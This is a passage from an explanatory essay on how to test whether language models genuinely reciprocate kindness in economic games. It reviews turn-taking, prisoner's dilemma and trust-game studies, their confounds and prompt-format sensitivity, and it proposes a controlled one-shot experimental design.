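### Meeting is not the same as taking turns

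A study of turn-taking therefore needs to measure how often the players coordinate, how equally they share the better outcome, and whether they actually alternate. A simple measure of alternation for a game of *T* rounds is

alternation = (consecutive pairs of rounds in which the players coordinate both times and the favoured player changes) / (*T* − 1)

The table below shows all three measures for ten rounds of the battle of the sexes. The GPT-4 rows are calculated from Akata and colleagues' results, with GPT-4 as player 1 when it played the program.

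| Match | Coordination | Fairness | Alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect turn-taking | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Football five times, then ballet five times | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Two players choosing at random, on average | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 and the alternating program | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4, predicting first, and the program | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| Two copies of GPT-4, both predicting first | 1 | 0 | 0 |

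The last row shows why a perfect coordination score proves little. The second row shows a weakness of the alternation measure, since two friends who each choose for five evenings in a row are also taking turns, only more slowly.

Models can also coordinate by accident. Llama 2 and one of the older GPT-3 models chose football in every round as either player, although player 2 prefers ballet, so two copies of either model always met. They were probably favouring a letter or the option listed first, as several smaller models did. The same habit would have made them collide in every round of the battle of the exes.

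A high score for one player doesn't show that it takes turns, either. Akata and colleagues compared models across many games by dividing each model's score by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its interest. In the battle of the sexes, a perfect turn-taker would score 0.85 on this measure, while a stubborn player whose partner always gave way would score 1.

*The Coordination Gap* studies this problem and proposes six measures of alternation, comparing each with what random players would achieve. It tests Q-learning agents, which use a simple form of reinforcement learning, rather than language models. The agents play a related game in groups of two to ten, which the paper compares to bear cubs sharing a jar of honey. A cub alone at the jar gets a full pawful, and several cubs get a small share each, but if they all rush in at once, the opening jams and nobody gets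 anything.

The agents often scored above 0.9 for fairness, yet alternated less than random players on all six measures. On one measure, agents without a memory of earlier rounds scored 20 percent below random players in pairs and 92 percent below them in groups of ten. Agents can therefore score very high on fairness while taking turns worse than random players, though this doesn't show that language models would fail in the same way.

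### Newer language models

Studies of more recent language models have mostly measured coordination alone. In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) ran ten-round games with Akata and colleagues' payoffs. They tested four models in five languages in February 2025, and told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish.

All four models coordinated better as the game went on. By the end, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same option as its partner almost every time, GPT-4o did so moderately often, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. When players were told to be selfish, coordination fell sharply, presumably because both insisted on their own favourite.

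Claude's near-perfect coordination could mean that the players alternated or that one of them always gave way. The second is especially likely when the researchers have told one player to be selfish and the other to be cooperative. Each player's separate score would help show which happened. Over ten rounds of perfect coordination, players who alternate get 85 points each, but if one always gives way, that player gets 70 and the other gets 100.

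A follow-up, *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), let each player send a message before every choice. Two people could use the first message to agree to take turns. But GPT-4o coordinated less with messages than without them, and Llama 4 Maverick's coordination declined slightly over the rounds when it could send messages. The results varied widely between languages and had wide confidence intervals. The main outcome was the two players' combined reward, which is 17 points whenever they meet, so it doesn't show who gave way.

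Affonso tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against several programs, one of which alternates between the two options. This program is well suited to distinguishing turn-taking from other strategies. A model that always chose its favourite option would match the program's choice in half of the rounds, one that copied the program's previous move would match it in one round at most, and one that took turns would match it in nearly all of them.

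He reports only each model's coordination rate averaged over six games, and these averages range from 0.62 to 0.85. One of the six is matching pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they don't. Skilled players would match about half the time in that game, so a higher average isn't necessarily better. The average also includes two stag hunts, where both players prefer the same outcome, so neither has to give way.

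Affonso also included a "transposed" battle of the sexes, which swaps the option each player prefers. This guards against a bias towards one option, but the players still have to choose the same label, so it cannot replace the battle of the exes. A model that always did the opposite of its partner's last move would look like a turn-taker in both of Affonso's versions.

Another researcher could use his public data to calculate how often players alternated. But the more capable models played only against programs, so the data can't show whether two such models would take turns with each other.

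### Giving way when it costs something

If a current model alternated perfectly in both games, that would rule out copying but not selfishness. When the partner is about to choose ballet, a player gets 7 points for choosing ballet and nothing for choosing football. A selfish player who correctly predicts that the partner will alternate will therefore alternate too. For this reason, Hawkins and Goldstone count alternation as an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

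The favour would become a real sacrifice if the rules were changed slightly so that the players took turns choosing first, and the other player saw that choice before responding. The second player would nearly always go along with it, because 7 points are better than none, so the first player would decide who gets 10 points and who gets 7. Choosing the partner's favourite would lower the first player's score by 3 points and raise the partner's by 3.

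Suppose the game has only two rounds. The partner chooses first in round 1, and the model chooses first in round 2. The model prefers football and the partner prefers ballet:

| Model's rule | Its choice after the partner chose football | Its choice after the partner chose ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Football | Football |
| Copy the partner's last choice | Football | Ballet |
| Generous to everybody | Ballet | Ballet |
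| Repay good with good and bad with bad | Ballet | Football |

Each rule gives a different pair of answers. No later round can reward the model for giving way, so a selfish model gains nothing by pretending to be unselfish.

The last pattern would still have two other possible explanations. The model might always do the opposite of its partner, which swapping one player's labels would reveal. Or it might only be equalising the totals, since after either first round, giving the other player 10 points in the second round leaves both with 17. A version of the receiver control, in which a coin instead of the partner decides the first round, would distinguish equalising from reciprocating.

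## What passing these tests would show about a model

If a model returns kindness in a game where copying would not produce it, the model is doing more than copying. It could still be following another rule unrelated to reciprocity, so a researcher has to exclude such rules before concluding that the model reciprocates.

### The argument against copying

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

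1. A copier repeats the label, amount or position of its partner's last move.
2. In this game, the kind reply repeats none of these.
3. The model gives the kind reply more often after kindness than after unkindness.
4. Therefore, the model does not merely copy.

The first premise is a definition. The word "merely" is necessary in the conclusion because a model could copy in some rounds and reciprocate in others.

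The second premise is about the game, so a researcher can check it before testing any model, but it is easy to get wrong. In a trust game with a multiplier of 3, for example, a receiver who copies the amount sent also returns a third of the money, so the multiplier has to vary to distinguish the two behaviors. Position is the easiest cue to overlook. Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 open models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* and found that swapping the order of two options lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

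Bin Tareaf also had groups of 24 agents try to agree on a name from a list of ten. They seemed to settle on one without any real negotiation, evidently helped by seeing the names in the same order. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably.

The third premise needs more evidence than a high rate of kind replies to kindness, because a model that returns 80 percent of favours may also help 80 percent of the partners who refused to help it. Tests should compare cases that differ only in how the partner treated the model.

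### Responding to the partner or repeating oneself

Han and colleagues show why the third premise can be hard to establish in a repeated game. Their five models played 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each against a copy of itself. The researchers then separated each model's response to its partner's last move from its tendency to repeat its own:

| Model | Response to partner | Persistence |
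|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 |

Tit-for-tat would score 1 and 0. All five models were more persistent than responsive, although the difference was small for Claude.

Some of this persistence could come from the instruction to be cooperative or selfish, and it is possible to estimate how much. Suppose a model ignores its partner and cooperates at a different rate under each instruction. If it cooperates half the time overall, its persistence will equal the square of the difference between the two rates. At all but the smallest payoffs, Qwen3's rates differed by 68 percentage points (it cooperated more when told to be selfish), which would produce a persistence of about 0.46. Claude's differed by 21 points, which would produce only 0.04. The instructions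 could therefore explain more than half of Qwen3's persistence but almost none of Claude's.

Persistence also isn't always the opposite of reciprocity. A player that cooperates until its partner defects, and then defects for the rest of the game, scores one half on both measures. It is responding to how its partner treated it, but it bases its moves on the whole history and not just the last move.

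Han and colleagues warn against a measure that they say other researchers often mistake for reciprocity. The measure is the player's rate of cooperation after its partner exploited it, minus its rate after it exploited its partner. This difference equals persistence minus the response to the partner. For Grok it is 0.50, which makes Grok look as if it rewards bad treatment, although its response to the partner was positive.

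A researcher can avoid the problem by giving the model a single decision in a new request, so that it has no earlier move of its own to repeat.

### Five other explanations

Even if all three premises are true, the model may be following one of at least five rules that are neither copying nor reciprocity.

A model that helps everybody can seem to reciprocate kindness if the researcher tests it only with kind partners. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) told five small open models that their partners would change between rounds. Several still cooperated more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 28.5 percent for people in similar experiments. Comparing a model's replies to kind and unkind partners rules out unconditional generosity as an explanation, as long as the model has enough to give the same amount in both cases.

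A model may return a favour only to equalise payoffs, since a favour usually leaves the giver poorer and the recipient richer. The receiver control rules out this explanation by creating the same inequality without a kind act. Researchers can do the same in other games by replacing the partner's choice with a coin toss.

A selfish player may repay a favour to get another one in a later round. The simplest control is a one-shot game. In a repeated game, behaviour in the last round provides some evidence if the players know it is the last. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) varied the chance that a repeated game would continue after each round, with players free to cooperate or defect. Expected lengths ranged from about 3 to 20 rounds, and cooperation was near its highest at about 13. Cooperation that increases with expected length is probably at least partly aimed at later gains, although here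 it did not keep rising in the longest games.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used single-round games with strangers. Each model saw a score summarizing how often the stranger had cooperated and some of the stranger's recent moves. The reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones. They cooperated only 12 points more often when told their own choice would be public, so concern for their own reputation probably explains little of the difference. Copying the stranger's moves could explain much more, because the record was a list of Cs and Ds and the models also had to answer C or D.

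The training data of language models probably includes many descriptions of the trust game and its results. A model might return a third of the money because it is repeating what people did in those experiments.

Bin Tareaf tested for recital by comparing four versions of each game. The first is the original, the second has a new story and new labels, and the third also has different numbers. The fourth changes the payoffs so that the familiar answer is no longer the profitable one. He also asked the models in a separate session whether they recognized the experiment.

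In the ultimatum game, the responder normally gets nothing after rejecting an offer, but in an altered version it gets 40 points. A responder who cares only about points should then reject any offer below 40. Only one of the 12 models set its threshold for accepting offers at 40. Two moved theirs partway there, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never had a threshold.

This experiment was about rejecting offers, but the method would also work for reciprocity if the researcher changed the payoffs so that the reply familiar from the literature harms the partner. Recognizing the experiment does not by itself disqualify a model, since it could know the famous result and still respond to the payoffs it is given.

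A model that misunderstands the rules can look generous when it is trying to be selfish. Han and colleagues described their payoffs as penalties, but the Chinese and Arabic prompts told the model to maximize its reward. If the partner chooses Option A, the model's penalty is 6 for Option A and 10 for Option B. If the partner chooses Option B, the penalties are 0 and 2. A selfish model that mistook these penalties for rewards would choose Option B, the cooperative option, every time.

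The obvious control is to ask the model what payoffs each combination of choices gives and which option helps the partner. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) used such a check with three models that are now very old. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes it as a way to verify that the models understood the rules. These questions should be in separate requests from the game, because asking which option is kind could prompt the model to choose it. A model that answers correctly may still not use the information when it plays. For example, GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate but still didn't take turns.

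### What a failure means

A model that fails to repay kindness may lack reciprocity, but it may also have reasoned badly about the game. Jung and colleagues found a case of this when models played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against programs that were either generous or extortionate. The generous programs always cooperated after the model cooperated, and sometimes even after it defected. The extortionate programs never cooperated after the model defected, and often defected even after it cooperated.

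The researchers measured how much more often each model cooperated with the generous programs. They also measured how much less often the model cooperated right after its partner betrayed it than right after mutual cooperation.

| Model | Generous minus extortionate | Fall after betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B with a reminder | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B) | 0.33 | 0.47 |
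| Gemma 3 12B | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a reminder | −0.10 | −0.18 |

The one-sentence reminder was that the best choice for one round may not produce the highest total score. Qwen3-8B seemed to need it, since its written reasoning ignored how its choice would affect later rounds. It calculated that if its partner cooperated with probability *p*, cooperating would earn 3*p* points on average and defecting would earn 4*p* + 1. It therefore concluded that it should defect, which is correct for a single round.

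With the reminder, Qwen3-8B kept cooperating with generous partners, so its earlier failure was not due to a lack of ability. Its cooperation already fell almost as far as it could after betrayal, and the reminder hardly changed that. *SODE* describes the reminder as working for several reasoning models but reports results only for this one. A summary table also compares Qwen3-8B's score of 0.80 with the reminder to the average of 0.29 for all three reasoning models without it. Qwen3-8B's own score without the reminder was 0.53.

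The reminder appeals to self-interest, but it doesn't seem to have made Qwen3-8B a better selfish player. A selfish player who thought ahead would usually cooperate with both kinds of program. According to the probabilities in *SODE*, always cooperating with the more extortionate program earns about 1.9 points a round, while always defecting earns 1. With the more generous program, the figures are 3 and 2.2. Qwen3-8B earned fewer points because it quickly stopped cooperating with the extortionate programs.

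Qwen3-8B's score of 0.80 on the first measure could reflect reciprocity, but tit-for-tat would score about 0.9. The score therefore doesn't show whether the model was repaying its partner or copying it.

A model may also represent information about the game but fail to act on it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) identified signals inside models that represented their beliefs about hidden facts in a game. Changing these signals only weakly affected the models' choices. If the same is true of beliefs about how a partner behaved, a model could register a kindness with little effect on its reply.

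Repeating the game with an instruction to repay kindness with kindness can help explain a failure. If the model still fails, the game is probably too difficult or the prompt too confusing, and the original result is weak evidence about reciprocity. If it succeeds, it has the ability but did not use it without being told. It might still have had a reason compatible with reciprocity, such as regarding the favour as a profitable investment that called for no thanks.

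### The same game in a different format

A model can also pass with one version of a prompt and fail with another. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.2 that it was a strategic player that wanted to maximize its payoff, then had it play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. They wrote the description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, with the same meaning in each.

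When its partner always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. Cooperating with such a partner earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so 2 points is the largest possible difference. GPT-5.2 must therefore have cooperated in nearly every round after reading the paragraph and defected in nearly every round after reading the table. A researcher who tried only one format would have concluded either that GPT-5.2 always returns cooperation or that it never does.

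In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), the same researchers report a fuller set of experiments with four models. The figures below are the largest differences in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points, when each model played a copy of itself:

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the self-description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
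| Wording of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Presentation of earlier rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, the largest difference was between the paragraph, which led to cooperation in 98.2 percent of choices, and the bulleted list, which led to 23.0 percent. The same change of format changed cooperation by an average of only 27 percentage points when GPT-5.2 played simple programs. Two copies can magnify a small difference because each responds to the other's defections. But with DeepSeek, the effect was smaller between two copies than against the programs.

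The format may have affected how strictly the models followed the instruction to maximize their payoffs. If so, the differences might be smaller without that instruction. Bin Tareaf's results are more reassuring, since changing only how the information was presented had a detectable effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes to the content. But nobody can know in advance whether presentation will affect a given model's response to a given prompt.

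Ye and colleagues argue that researchers should make claims only as strong as the checks behind them. An exploratory result needs modest checks, a claim about why something happens needs stronger ones, and policy advice needs the strongest. "This model reciprocates" is a claim about why the model helps, not just a report that it cooperated in one game, so it should hold across different formats, wordings and orders of the options.

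### Two meanings of "genuine"

Suppose a model passes every test in every format. Whether its reciprocity is genuine then depends on which of two things the word means.

On one view, reciprocity is a pattern of behaviour. A model reciprocates if, across many different games, its help depends on how its partner treated it and the tests reveal no other explanation. It doesn't matter that the model learned this from human writing, since people also learn from others to return favours. This view makes reciprocity testable, and it is enough for someone who only wants to predict the model's behaviour in similar situations.

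On the other view, reciprocity is a motive, as Cox defined it. Economists infer this motive from controlled experiments because they assume that people have motives. Many researchers do not assume this about language models. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) infers models' "intentions" from their moves, but cautions that such behaviour "does not reflect genuine intentions or internal goals".

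A weaker version of this view requires only an internal cause, which researchers can look for without deciding whether models have motives. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for an internal cause of generosity. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B to act generously or selfishly in the dictator game and found internal features that differed between the two cases. They then strengthened or weakened these features while the model played other games. As the sender in a trust game, the model normally invested 16.4 percent of its money. It invested 43.2 percent when the researchers shifted the features toward generosity and 2.8 percent when they shifted them toward selfishness.

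The same features affect giving in several games, but this isn't evidence of reciprocity, because a sender has no favour to repay. It may not even be evidence of pure generosity. The generous direction also raised the smallest offer the model would accept in the ultimatum game, whereas a purely generous responder would accept less. The features may have more to do with fairness.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, came closer to reciprocity by studying forgiveness in Qwen 2.5 7B. When they strengthened an internal signal for forgiveness, the model sounded more forgiving towards a partner that had betrayed it in a trust game, but it made less forgiving choices, recommending small transfers as a cautious way to rebuild trust. A model's stated motives are therefore poor evidence of what it will do. Sun and Zhang also found partly separate signals for the model's own altruism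 and for the altruism it expects from others. This suggests that researchers might eventually distinguish a sender's gratitude from its forecast of what its partner will do by looking inside the model.

Changing behaviour by strengthening a signal does not prove that the signal represents one specific thing. *TrustMI* (2026), which altered how much AI assistants trust their users, makes this point about trust. A convincing signal for reciprocity would be active when a partner chose to help but not when a coin toss produced the same help. Strengthening it should make the model repay more favours without making it more generous to strangers. None of these studies tested for such a signal.

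Researchers need the games to know which behaviour an internal cause should explain, so searching for that cause cannot replace the games. But the search could help them predict what a model will do in situations the games don't cover.

### One design for all the rivals

One small experiment can combine the separate controls. Two players start with 10 points each. The partner chooses X or Y, and then the model does. For each player, one option does nothing and the other is a favour that takes 1 point from the player who chooses it and gives the other player 3. The model is told that the two will never meet again and that the partner didn't know the model would get a choice. The partner therefore can't have done the favour in the hope of getting one back, and the model can't be returning it to avoid disappointing the partner.

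The experiment varies four things:

- The partner's option is either the favour or the one that does nothing.
- Either the partner chooses, or a coin toss chooses for it.
- The favour has either the same letter for both players or different letters.
- The model's payment usually gives the partner 3 points, but in an altered version it takes 3 points away.

The result to look at is the gap, which is how often the model pays after a favour minus how often it pays after none. Each rule predicts the following gaps:

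| Model's rule | Partner chose, same letters | Partner chose, different letters | Coin chose, same letters | Coin chose, different letters | Payment harms partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its points unless a later round would reward it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Help everybody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the letter | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Choose the other letter | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equalise the totals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
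| Recite that people pay back favours | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Repay kindness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 or −1 |

In the last column, the partner makes the choice and the gap is an average over both arrangements of the letters. A reciprocator that also pays to punish partners who refused to help has a gap of −1 in that column. The first two rules have the same gaps, but a selfish model never pays, while a generous one pays unless doing so would harm the partner.

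An equaliser looks like a reciprocator when the partner chooses. After a favour, the model has 13 points and the partner has 9, so returning the favour leaves both with 12. The coin toss exposes the equaliser because the totals are the same but there is no kindness to repay. A single score combines the first four gaps:

reciprocity score = ½ (sum of the two gaps when the partner chose) − ½ (sum of the two gaps when the coin chose)

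A reciprocator scores 1. Every other rule in the table scores 0, except recital, which can also score 1 if the model recites that people don't repay favours that come by chance. Its gap in the altered version would still distinguish it from a reciprocator.

The researcher should randomize the order of the options so that position cannot serve as a cue. They should ask comprehension questions in separate requests and repeat every prompt with an announcement that nine more rounds will follow. If the gaps appear only after that announcement, the model was probably acting to benefit in the later rounds.

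These choices produce 24 prompts. Sending each one 100 times in each of three formats (paragraph, list and table) would take 7,200 requests. The margin of error for the one-shot score would be at most 8 percentage points overall and 14 for each format. The scores for the three formats should appear separately, since the same average could come from a model that reciprocates some of the time in every format or from one that reciprocates only when the prompt contains a table.

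A high score would still come from only one game. To show a pattern across games, the researcher would need to add the coin toss to both a trust game with several multipliers and a turn-taking game in which giving way lowers a player's payoff. If a model repaid favours in all three games, its behaviour would be hard to explain by any rule in the table other than reciprocity.
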